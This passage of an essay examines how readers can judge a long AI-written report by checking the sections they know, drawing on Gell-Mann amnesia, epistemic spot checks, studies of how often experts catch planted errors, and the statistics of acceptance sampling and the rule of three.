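# Judging AI-written arguments by checking the sections one knows

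## What it means to judge a long text by the parts one knows

People who read a long text on many subjects usually know a few of those subjects well and the others barely at all. They often check the parts they know and use the result to decide how far to trust the rest. This habit is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI has created more occasions for it. A deep research report (a long cited report by an AI system that searches for sources and combines them) can cover ten disciplines, more than any reader has mastered.

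Suppose an AI system has written a document arguing that a government should build small nuclear reactors. The document has ten sections with 40 claims in each, or 400 in all. A claim is one checkable statement, such as the price of a transformer or the content of a licensing rule. The reader is an engineer who knows electricity grids and the costs of large construction projects. Two of the sections cover those subjects, and the reader can judge their 80 claims directly. These are the reader's familiar sections. The other 320 claims concern reactor physics, fuel supply, licensing law, waste and other matters that the reader doesn't know enough about to judge.

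At fifteen minutes a claim, the whole document would take 100 hours to check and the two familiar sections 20. The full check would probably take even longer, because claims in an unfamiliar field take far more time. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who has checked many books this way, once estimated that a really thorough check of a single paragraph in a published paper would take 10 to 20 hours. The reader could suspend judgment on the other 320 claims, but people seem to find that hard with an AI answer in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments in which access to incorrect AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to decline a question.

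In *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked a sample report from OpenAI's product page on smartphones, a subject he knows well. He picked one figure, the split of the Japanese market, which the report put at 69% iPhone and 31% Android. One of the two cited sources had not shown such a number for over a year. The other led back to a research firm whose figures were nearly the reverse, 63% Android and 36% iPhone. (A Japanese regulator's survey had it at about 53% to 47%, also in Android's favour.) Evans concluded that he could not trust a table with any mistakes in it, and that checking every number would save him no time over doing the work himself. He thought the same of ten pages of text. He judged the whole report by one number, chosen because it was easy to check, and that form of reasoning still applies even though the system he tested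 is long out of date.

Newer systems still make errors that only a specialist would notice. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers, a qualitative study of poetry workshops, and the summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27% (*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, 2026). The study had not looked at memory at all. He writes that he caught the invention only because he had written the paper. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the concern that people may stop checking once AI is right often enough.

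### Gell-Mann amnesia

Some readers find errors in writing about their own field but draw no lesson from them. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect in a speech about speculation in the media. A reader opens the newspaper at a story on a subject they know, such as physics for Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton, and sees that the journalist has understood nothing. Sometimes the story has cause and effect backwards; Crichton called these the "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader is exasperated or amused, then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton named the effect after Gell-Mann because they had once discussed it, and he cheerfully admitted that he used the famous name to make the effect sound more important.

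He contrasted it with a legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which he translated as "untruthful in one part, untruthful in all". He said that courts and ordinary people discount a witness who has lied to them, and that newspaper readers should do the same. He thought the rest of the paper was almost certainly not worth their time.

Crichton offered no data for this, and said at the start of the speech that he would not. His description is easy to recognise, but his advice is shakier. Different reporters wrote the physics story and the foreign news, so errors in one are evidence about the other only through what the two share, such as editors, deadlines and the paper's general standards. One AI system wrote all ten sections of the reactor document, which seems a better reason to apply a verdict on some sections to the rest. Whether it is depends on how evenly such systems perform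 across subjects, and only testing can settle that.

King, a professional evaluator, reports the same lapse with AI tools in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (2025). He finds that their drafts on familiar topics always need correcting, yet he took an answer about the best gluten-free flour for fish batter at face value. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their experiences with AI fabrications had left their trust unchanged, while 31% described a significant loss. One participant described the opposite of King's lapse, a rule of never trusting ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. These are self-reports about trust in general, so they are weak evidence of how people judge the unfamiliar parts of a text after checking the familiar ones.

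### Epistemic spot checks

Van Nostrand's method assumes that the accuracy of the parts one can check is evidence about the rest, which Crichton's reader forgets. The entry *Epistemic Spot Check* on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning, credits her with inventing the method and explains that checking every claim in a book takes too long. She looked up a few claims from early in a book and used the results to decide whether to keep reading and how much to believe. She was publishing these checks by June 2017. More generally, to spot-check a document is to check some of its claims in order to judge the whole. The engineer with the reactor document does this too, using professional knowledge instead of a search engine.

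Prior knowledge mattered even to a checker who was looking everything up. Van Nostrand checked one book's claim that nobody built ships larger than the Romans' until the 15th century. Web searches by her and three other people seemed to confirm it. At the last moment she thought to check Chinese ships, which had passed the Roman size about a century before European ships did. She thought of this only because she already knew that China had been ahead of Europe in most things at the time, and she noted that reliably catching such errors would take far longer than her checks did.

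By the end of 2019 she had several complaints about the method she had invented. It steered her towards a verdict of trust or don't trust, when she would have learned more by working out the author's model of the subject and testing that. It favoured claims that were easy to prove over important ones. It was also no use for judging a book that was both badly flawed and deeply insightful. She began to look instead for what she called load-bearing facts, the ones on which an author's model rests.

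Two books on the end of the western Roman empire show why. Her spot checks found almost no errors in either Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* or Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Yet the books give very different causes for the same event, and each barely discusses the other's explanation. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book but only six times in Ward-Perkins's, mostly where he dismisses the idea. A reader who had checked only one of the books would have found almost no errors and had no idea that a rival account existed.

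Van Nostrand went on using the method with mixed feelings. In *Review: Martyr Made Podcast* (2021) she checked the 90-minute opening of a 30-hour history series, along with some claims from later episodes that the argument depended on. She expected the facts to be true but feared they would be unrepresentative, which she counts among the hardest things to judge. She reported with relief that the series did well. The check had been sound for the history podcasts, and in a November 2022 note she stood by her verdict on them, but she added that the same author's work on current events had become "increasingly deranged".

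### Goldman's novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who cannot become an expert can be justified in believing one expert over another when the two disagree. He divided experts' statements into esoteric ones, whose truth the layperson cannot judge, and exoteric ones, which the layperson can check. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. The layperson is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so knowing that the premises are true would not be enough to assess the argument.

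Goldman went through five kinds of evidence that a novice might use anyway:

- the arguments of the two experts, including how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including their formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- past track records.

He was cautious about most of these. A smooth, quick answer may come from mastery or only from good coaching. Agreement from more experts adds weight only if they are at least partly independent, because a disciple who would repeat the master's opinion whether or not it was true adds nothing.

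Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but someone who cannot judge answers in a field cannot mark an expert's past answers in it either. He replied that a statement may be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (others can judge it too) at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Still, novices can rarely get hold of the records they need, and Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

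The reader of the reactor document is in an odder position than Goldman's novice, because the document has only one author, with no rival to answer it, and the reader is an expert on two of its subjects and a novice on the other eight. In the two subjects they know, the reader can do what Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration, which means using their own opinions on a subject to assess someone else's authority in it. This produces a track record of a kind, but Goldman's track records stay within one field, so that good eclipse predictions are evidence only about further eclipse predictions. The reader wants to use a record in grid engineering as grounds for trusting the author on nuclear fuel, and Goldman's argument doesn't support that.

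### The four steps of the inference

This kind of judgment was central to a dispute in Australia. In July 2025 the country's employment department published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, came across a reference to a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Deloitte found more errors when it reviewed the report, and the revised version also removed an invented quotation attributed to a federal judge.

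According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, Rudge then said that nobody could trust the recommendations either. Deloitte replied that the corrections did not affect the findings. In a letter later released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), it explained that staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. On that account, the false footnotes reveal little about the main analysis. But Deloitte also disclosed in the letter that the team had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the employment department's consent, to help analyse the system's computer code, work that a welfare lawyer could not have checked by recognising a colleague's name.

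Anyone who goes from a check of familiar sections to trust in the whole document takes four steps:

1. The reader finds the errors in the familiar section.
2. The familiar section is a fair sample of the document.
3. Its accuracy carries over to the other sections.
4. Accurate claims make a sound conclusion.

The error rate is the share of claims in a section or document that are false or unsupported. The detection rate is the share of errors in the checked text that the checker finds. Suppose that 8 of the 80 grid and construction claims are wrong, an error rate of 10%, and that the engineer finds 6 of them, a detection rate of 75%. The engineer will then estimate an error rate of 7.5% and expect 24 errors among the other 320 claims, rather than the 32 they would have expected if they had found all 8.

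Both forecasts assume that the unread sections resemble the familiar ones, and steps 2 and 3 cover different ways that assumption could fail. Step 2 concerns how the 80 claims were chosen, which was based on the engineer's professional experience rather than at random. Step 3 concerns the AI system, which may be better at grid engineering than at licensing law. Drawing claims at random from all ten sections would remove the need for step 3, but the engineer would be unable to judge most of those claims.

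Step 4 would remain even if all 400 claims had passed. The reactor document could be accurate in every line and still omit a cheaper way to generate the same electricity, as each of the two Roman histories omits the other's explanation.

A reader who rejects the whole document after finding errors is making a related inference, but one that can fail in different ways. Missed errors hardly matter, because the ones found are enough to start from. The inference's strength depends on whether the recommendation relies on the claims that turned out false. Deloitte's Canadian firm also faced this question in 2025, over a government report that cited fictional papers. It told Fortune (2025) that AI had supported only a small number of the citations and that it stood firmly behind the recommendations.

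## How reliably experts find errors in their own field

The engineer's detection rate of 75%, or six of the eight errors in the grid and construction sections, was only an assumption. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured a similar rate by asking specialists to check deep research reports on questions the specialists had written themselves. As a group, the specialists probably did worse than the engineer.

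### Specialists checking AI reports

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they would be checking. Huang and colleagues chose students over professors because, in trial runs, senior researchers had often been less attuned to fine details. Each specialist wrote six research questions. Three AI systems (OpenAI's, Google's and one built on the open Qwen model) each wrote two reports in reply, and the specialist picked the one from each system that they felt most confident checking.

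A report could contain hundreds of claims, and a hard one could take hours to settle, so the researchers sampled about 40 per report. They favoured claims that mattered most to the report's argument and those that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. They counted each sentence as one claim, which failed if any part of it failed.

The researchers mixed these claims with hidden checks, which were claims they already knew to be true or false. They made each false claim by putting an error into a real sentence from a report. The true ones were narrow statements they had checked against the cited source. They aimed for four false claims to every true one, and the final set had 120 false claims and 23 true ones. The specialists knew that the test contained hidden checks and that their full pay depended on passing them.

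Working without AI help, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Only 23 of the claims were true, so most of the 56 mistakes must have been false claims that the specialists accepted. Huang and colleagues don't report how many, but the totals give a range. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. People who know their field are unlikely to have rejected every true claim, so the detection rate was probably under 60%.

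Accuracy depends heavily on how many errors a text contains, so the detection rate is a more useful measure, and 60.8% should not be read as the share of claims that experts get right in general. A specialist who marked every hidden claim false without reading it would have scored 84%. A checker who catches 55% of errors and passes 95% of true claims would also score about 84% on the reports' own sentences, 27% of which were judged unsupported.

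The specialists could see the planted errors once someone had pointed them out. About a month later, the researchers showed them the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts, which suggests that the errors were fair.

The conditions were also more favourable than most readers can expect. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate when they worked even slightly outside their speciality. Someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on models that look up documents before answering, and the reverse was also true. People's knowledge became outdated when they changed topics, and their attention declined over long sessions. The part of a text that a reader knows well may therefore be smaller than they think. An engineer who designs substations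 knows electricity grids, for example, but may not be a specialist in wholesale power prices.

### Ruling on evidence from an AI verifier

The same specialists did far better once they no longer had to find all the evidence themselves. Huang and colleagues call their procedure audit-then-score. An AI verifier checks each claim and, if it disagrees with the current verdict, submits its own with reasons and evidence. The specialist, acting as auditor, compares the two arguments and keeps the stronger. The researchers then score the verifier against the revised verdicts.

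Huang and colleagues ran four rounds. The specialists worked unaided in the first, then audited with a stronger verifier in each of the next three. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% unaided to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. They did not know how good the verifiers were, and knew from the instructions only that both they and the AI had made mistakes.

The first audit accounts for most of the gain. In the researchers' breakdown, the specialists corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes, all on claims where the verifier was right. On another 16 claims, both they and the verifier had been wrong, and the specialists fixed none of these on a second look. This suggests that rechecking alone would have achieved little, though the study had no comparison group that only rechecked. The verifier was wrong on 23 claims that the specialists had got right, and they switched to the wrong answer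 on only four.

So the specialists could usually tell a good case from a bad one in their own field, but they had mostly failed to find the evidence. This is some comfort to a reader who has a good verifier, but an expert who reads a familiar section and relies on memory is much closer to the position of the specialists in the unaided round.

### Planted errors in peer review

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to the journal's reviewers. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses.

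Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 BMJ reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. The papers reported randomised controlled trials, which have well-known rules, so reviewers had a fair idea of what to look for. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a separate study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of such trials.

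Training doesn't seem to be an easy fix. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback made no difference to the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials.

These detection rates are lower than any consistent with DeepFact's results, and the difference in task may explain part of the gap. A peer reviewer reads a whole paper and comments on whatever seems worth mentioning. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and stop there, so the counts could understate what reviewers would find if asked to keep looking. DeepFact's specialists had to give a verdict on every claim they were shown. An engineer who reads the grid section from start to finish, noting whatever looks odd, is working more like a peer reviewer and will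 probably miss more errors than one who stops to judge each claim.

### Fields where errors are easier to find

Detection also varies a lot by subject. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged long answers that GPT-4 had written to medical exam questions, most of which the model had got wrong. A single clinician rejected only 44% of the 160 flawed answers, even though the clinicians could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

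Programmers in the same project rejected 98% of faulty programs. They had a great advantage, because they could check a suspicion by looking for an input on which the program failed, and the researchers asked them to supply one. Lawyers came in between, rejecting 82% of flawed sentences, but their set was easier because Recchia and colleagues had already removed the sentences on which the original legal reviewers disagreed.

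The reactor document probably contains claims of all these kinds. The engineer can check the current in a cable by recalculating it, which is almost as decisive as running a test on a program. Judging whether a new transmission line would take eight years or twelve is more like making a medical judgment.

### The errors that experts miss

There is less evidence about which types of error experts miss. Huang and colleagues sorted their planted errors into types, such as misattributed sources, overgeneralisation and dropped qualifiers, but did not report a detection rate for each type. Their examples suggest why such errors are hard to see.

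In one example, researchers altered a report on antibiotic resistance in soil by swapping the citations for two findings, one from a 2025 paper and the other from a 2012 paper. An expert who knows that both findings are correct could read the altered sentence and see nothing wrong. The AI systems also made errors like this on their own. One report stated that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. Other studies had found similar preferences, but this trial was still running and the cited press release did not mention it. General knowledge of the field could even make this kind of error harder to catch, because it makes the claim sound right.

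Another planted error changed a sentence about language learners. The original described perseverance as one of several factors associated with better listening scores. In the altered version, perseverance was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence. The topic, the study and the direction of the effect were still correct.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from AI answers about politics and current events. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that specialists had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim had an identifiable defect that made its truth debatable. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The specialists had instructions to mark ambiguous claims as true, which must account for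 some of the 60%. Still, a knowledgeable reader can easily overlook an error like "all" in place of "most".

Errors may be hardest to find when the argument's conclusion is correct. Recchia and colleagues also showed programmers explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons. An individual programmer identified the same flaw as the reference annotation in only 26% of cases. This was partly because people disagreed about which flaw to name, but the researchers believed that people often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion.

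### When experts disagree

All these figures assume that someone knows which claims are false. In NewsBench, even experienced fact-checkers often disagreed about that. Wilde and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The fact-checkers' alpha on whether claims were true was 0.39 in the final test and 0.47 in an earlier set. They agreed much more on what type of source an answer had cited (0.83) and even on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

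In a set where about a fifth of the claims are false, an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts give the same verdict on roughly 80% of claims, compared with 68% by chance. Wilde and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim and seldom about the facts. Their example was a claim that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Many states do say so, and experts can reasonably differ on whether the evidence supports "most".

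The surgical arguments in FindTheFlaws show a similar spread. At least one of two medical reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, and the other accepted 479 of these. It is hard to say how many of the 479 were errors that one reviewer missed and how many were sound sentences that the other wrongly rejected. An engineer checking the reactor document alone would have only one list of errors and wouldn't see such disagreement, though a colleague with the same training might have produced a rather different list.

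### Correct claims that experts reject

Checkers also make the opposite mistake of marking a correct claim as wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, which specialists had contributed with their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

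Errors seem to be common in physics questions written by experts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test. Every attempt at these questions by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had officially been marked wrong. The physicists found that the model had really erred on eight. On 86, the question or its official answer was defective, and on the other four, a correct answer had been marked wrong.

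A very strong model disagreed with the answer key on all 98 of those questions, so they are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong overall. But a reader who marks up a good AI-written document selects cases in much the same way. Suppose only 2% of the 80 claims the engineer checks are false, or one or two claims. If the engineer also wrongly objects to 5% of the true ones, that adds about four false alarms, and most of the "errors" on the list would be the engineer's own.

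False alarms matter most to a reader who wants to reject the document, because that reader has no grounds for rejecting it if the errors they found are not real.

### Correcting the observed error rate

If both kinds of mistake are known, it is possible to correct for them. Sensitivity is another name for the detection rate, and specificity is the share of true claims that the checker passes. The observed rate is the share of all checked claims that the checker marks as false, and it combines the errors found with the false alarms:

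$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a checker with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 8% of claims as false, the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.5%. Of 1,000 claims, about 55 would be false. The checker would catch 33 of these, miss 22, and wrongly mark 47 true claims as false. Even though the checker misses four in ten errors, the 8% observed rate is still too high because the false alarms outnumber the missed errors.

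The answer is very sensitive to specificity. Here are the corrected rates for the same observed 8%:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.45 | Sensitivity 0.6 | Sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 17.8% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| 0.98 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | 7.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is plausible. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws accepted 92% of correct answers, so a checker like them would object to about 8% of the claims in a flawless text. But the 92% comes from only 62 correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval extends to almost 99%. If the true acceptance rate is at that upper end and the checker has the clinicians' sensitivity of 0.44, objections to 8% of the claims could instead come from a text in which about 16% are false.

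Few readers know their own sensitivity or specificity, and they can measure them directly only by testing themselves on text in which someone else has planted errors. False alarms are easier to reduce than missed errors. An engineer who has marked six or seven of 80 claims as wrong has time to look up each one, but missed errors could be anywhere among the other 73 or so. Auditors count both kinds of mistake as nonsampling risk, which checking more claims in the same way does not reduce.

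## What a random sample of claims can show

Even if the engineer could judge all 400 claims in the reactor document without missing an error or raising a false alarm, a check of 80 claims drawn at random could mislead, because the error rate among those 80 might by chance be lower or higher than among the other 320. This is called sampling risk. It is much easier to calculate than the risk of a checker's own mistakes, and manufacturers have calculated it for about a century.

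### Dodge and Romig's sampling plans

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on the problem at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, which bought and made parts by the thousand. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they argued that only the least inspection that does the job can be justified. Their method became known as acceptance sampling. The US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing all of them would have left none to use.

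In the simplest kind of plan, the inspector draws n items at random and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, a factory normally produces 1% defective parts and ships them in batches of 1,000. The customer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 5% defective. The plan that achieves this with the least inspection on average is to check 130 parts and accept the batch if three or fewer are defective. If four or more are defective, the inspector checks the other 870 as well. That seldom happens while production is normal, so the inspector checks an average of only 164 parts per batch.

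A document can be treated as a batch of claims, but sampling saves less work for someone reading a single document than for someone checking many batches. If the sample failed the check, the reader would have to go through all 400 claims, with no long run of other batches to spread that work over.

### The operating characteristic curve

Let p be the true error rate. If the batch is very large, each randomly drawn claim is false with probability p, whatever the other draws turned up. The chance that d particular claims in the sample are false and the rest true is therefore $p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$. There are $n!/(d!(n-d)!)$ ways to choose which d claims are the false ones, so the probability of drawing exactly d errors is

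$$P(d) = \frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\,p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$$

This is the binomial distribution. The plan accepts the batch when d is anywhere from 0 to c, so the probability of acceptance is the sum of those terms:

$$P_a = P(0) + P(1) + \dots + P(c)$$

A graph of this probability for every possible error rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works it out for a plan with n = 52 and c = 3:

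| True error rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 98.0% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% |
| 7% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

At fifteen minutes a claim, this plan would take the engineer 13 hours. It would almost always pass a document with errors in 1% of its claims and usually reject one with errors in 12%. But it would pass a document with 5% errors about three times in four, and one with 7% about half the time.

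A plan's producer's risk is the chance that it rejects a batch that is good enough, and its consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts one that is too bad. Neither can be calculated until someone decides which error rates count as good enough and too bad. If the engineer chose 2% as good enough and 12% as too bad, the (52, 3) plan would have a producer's risk of 2% and a consumer's risk of 11.5%. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as the usual values for the two risks.

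The closer together the two error rates are, the more items an inspector has to check. The same chapter gives plans for a batch of 500, not much larger than the reactor document. To accept a batch with 5% errors about 95% of the time, and one with 15% errors only about 20% of the time, an inspector needs to check 51 items and allow up to five errors. If the bad batch has 8% errors instead of 15%, the inspector has to check 226 items. For the engineer, that increases the checking time from about 13 hours to 57.

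Checking in two stages saves some of this work. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives plans in which the inspector takes a second sample only when the first is inconclusive. In the textbook's example, the inspector checks 88 items from a batch of 1,000, accepts the batch if at most one is bad, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are bad, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most four bad items in total. This plan accepts a batch with 5% bad items about 8% of the time, the same as a single sample of 134 with three bad items allowed. Very good and very bad batches usually need only the first 88 checks.

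### When the checker finds no errors

NIST warns that these plans are meant for deciding about a batch, not for estimating its quality. A reader who has checked 80 claims and found no errors will probably still want an estimate, or at least a limit on how bad the document could be.

The chance of drawing n claims and finding no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient has come to harm:

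$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It is common in drug safety, where a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still be real.

| Claims checked, no errors found | 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 1% | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 5% |
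|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% | 36% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 67% | 13% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 3.75% | 45% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 13% | under 0.01% |

Ten clean claims are worth very little, since even a document in which a quarter of the claims are false would produce them about one time in 18. Eighty are worth much more. They limit the error rate to about 3.7%, or 15 false claims in 400. (The binomial formula treats the document as endless. An exact calculation for 80 claims out of 400 lowers the limit to 13 false claims, all of them among the 320 that nobody checked.)

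An engineer who checks 80 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors still can't tell whether the document is perfect or has a few errors. If 1% of the claims in the reactor document are false, it contains four false claims, and a random check of 80 would miss all four about 41% of the time. To rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence, the engineer would have to check 211 claims, more than half the document, and find no errors.

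The range of plausible error rates is also wide when the sample contains errors. If the engineer's six errors had come from 80 claims drawn at random, the observed error rate would be 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 16%.

The 95% means that if more than 3.7% of the claims were false, a clean sample of 80 would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3.7% also depends on what the reader knew beforehand, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Their example is a new contrast agent for medical scans, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. But doctors would have had some reason to expect the two agents to be similar. When Winkler and colleagues included a prior belief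 of that kind, the upper limit fell to 0.11%.

Prior knowledge can also make a clean sample less reassuring. Suppose the engineer's past experience with this AI system counts as much as checking 100 claims and finding 10 false, and the new document is the same sort of work. Adding 80 claims with no errors gives 10 errors in 180, so the engineer's best estimate of the error rate would still be 5.6%, well above the rule of three's upper limit of 3.75%.

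### The conditions for a valid sample

Dodge and Romig describe drawing a random sample by numbering the items, putting chips with matching numbers in a bowl, mixing them thoroughly and taking out as many as the sample requires. A reader could number the claims from 1 to 400 and have a computer pick 80 at random. The engineer's two familiar sections also contain 80 claims, but they are familiar because of the engineer's career and were not drawn at random, so none of the limits above apply to them.

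The batch also has to be defined, and preferably uniform. Dodge and Romig warned against combining goods made under different conditions, because their quality might differ. A document with ten sections on ten subjects may well be such a mixture. A random draw from all 400 claims would still give a fair figure for the whole, but it would be of little use for judging any one section. Where quality may vary within a batch, their later paper recommends sampling each part in proportion to its size, which here means eight claims from each section. Finding no errors in eight claims only limits a section's error rate to about 31%. If 10 of the 40 claims on licensing law were false, that section would still pass a check of eight about 8% of the time.

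Inspectors also need items they can pass or fail one at a time. Manufactured parts are already separate items, but someone has to divide a document into claims before sampling them. A sentence that gives a price, a date and a source could count as one claim or three, and the error rate will depend on which. DeepFact's rule that a sentence fails if any part of it fails would give a higher rate than counting the three parts separately. Either rule can work if the reader chooses it in advance and applies it throughout.

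The calculations also assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. A checker who finds only 60% of errors would have to raise the 3.7% limit to about 6%. Dodge and Romig advised against sampling for a product's vital features if it is feasible to check every item. A document's conclusion can depend on a single claim, which a random sample of 80 out of 400 has only a one-in-five chance of including.

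### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whom Japanese manufacturers credited with much of their success, thought that industry relied far too much on inspection. The third of his 14 points for managers was to stop depending on inspection and build quality into the product from the start (Baudin 2012, *Deming's Point 3 of 14*). According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, he described relying on inspection as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". He accepted, though, that checking every item might be necessary where safety was at stake.

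There is also a mathematical argument against sampling, based on a result that Alexander Mood published in 1943 and Deming later took up. Barnett (1991) explains it in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, a reply to two writers who had, in his view, drawn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a stable process makes 3% of its items defective, each independently of the rest, and an inspector checks 80 items from a batch of 400. The other 320 will contain 9.6 defective items on average, whether the inspector found none or six. The result of the check is therefore no reason to inspect the remainder or to leave it alone. If an AI system made errors in this way, at a known and constant rate, a spot check would reveal nothing about the claims the reader hadn't checked.

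Barnett replies that the sample is still informative about the batch because it is part of the batch. That is correct, but it doesn't much help a reader who wants to know about the other 320 claims. A better reply is that Mood's result requires a fixed error rate, which the reader doesn't know, so the sample is evidence about the system that wrote the document and therefore about the unchecked claims. If the document is equally likely to have come from a system with 2% errors or one with 10%, the engineer should expect about 19 errors in any 320 claims before checking anything. Finding no errors in 80 claims is about 900 times more likely with the better system, so the engineer should then expect between six and seven errors in the remaining 320.

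Dodge and Romig anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that a factory could often do without inspection if quality could be held constant, but that people and machines were bound to fail from time to time.

Deming did not reject sampling altogether. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969), he listed acceptance sampling, "where appropriate", among the uses of statistical methods. His *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) distinguishes enumerative studies, which count how many items in a fixed set are of some kind, from analytic studies, which aim to improve the process that will make future items. Setting a fair price for an inventory is an enumerative problem, and so is deciding how far to trust a document that is already written. The engineer can't retrain the AI system, but Deming's advice seems right for its developer, who can, because a better system would improve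 every later document.

His objection still has some force for the reader, because a spot check corrects few of the errors in a document. If 40 of the 400 claims are false, a random sample of 80 will contain about eight of them, and about 32 will remain after the engineer fixes those.

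## Why familiar sections are not a random sample

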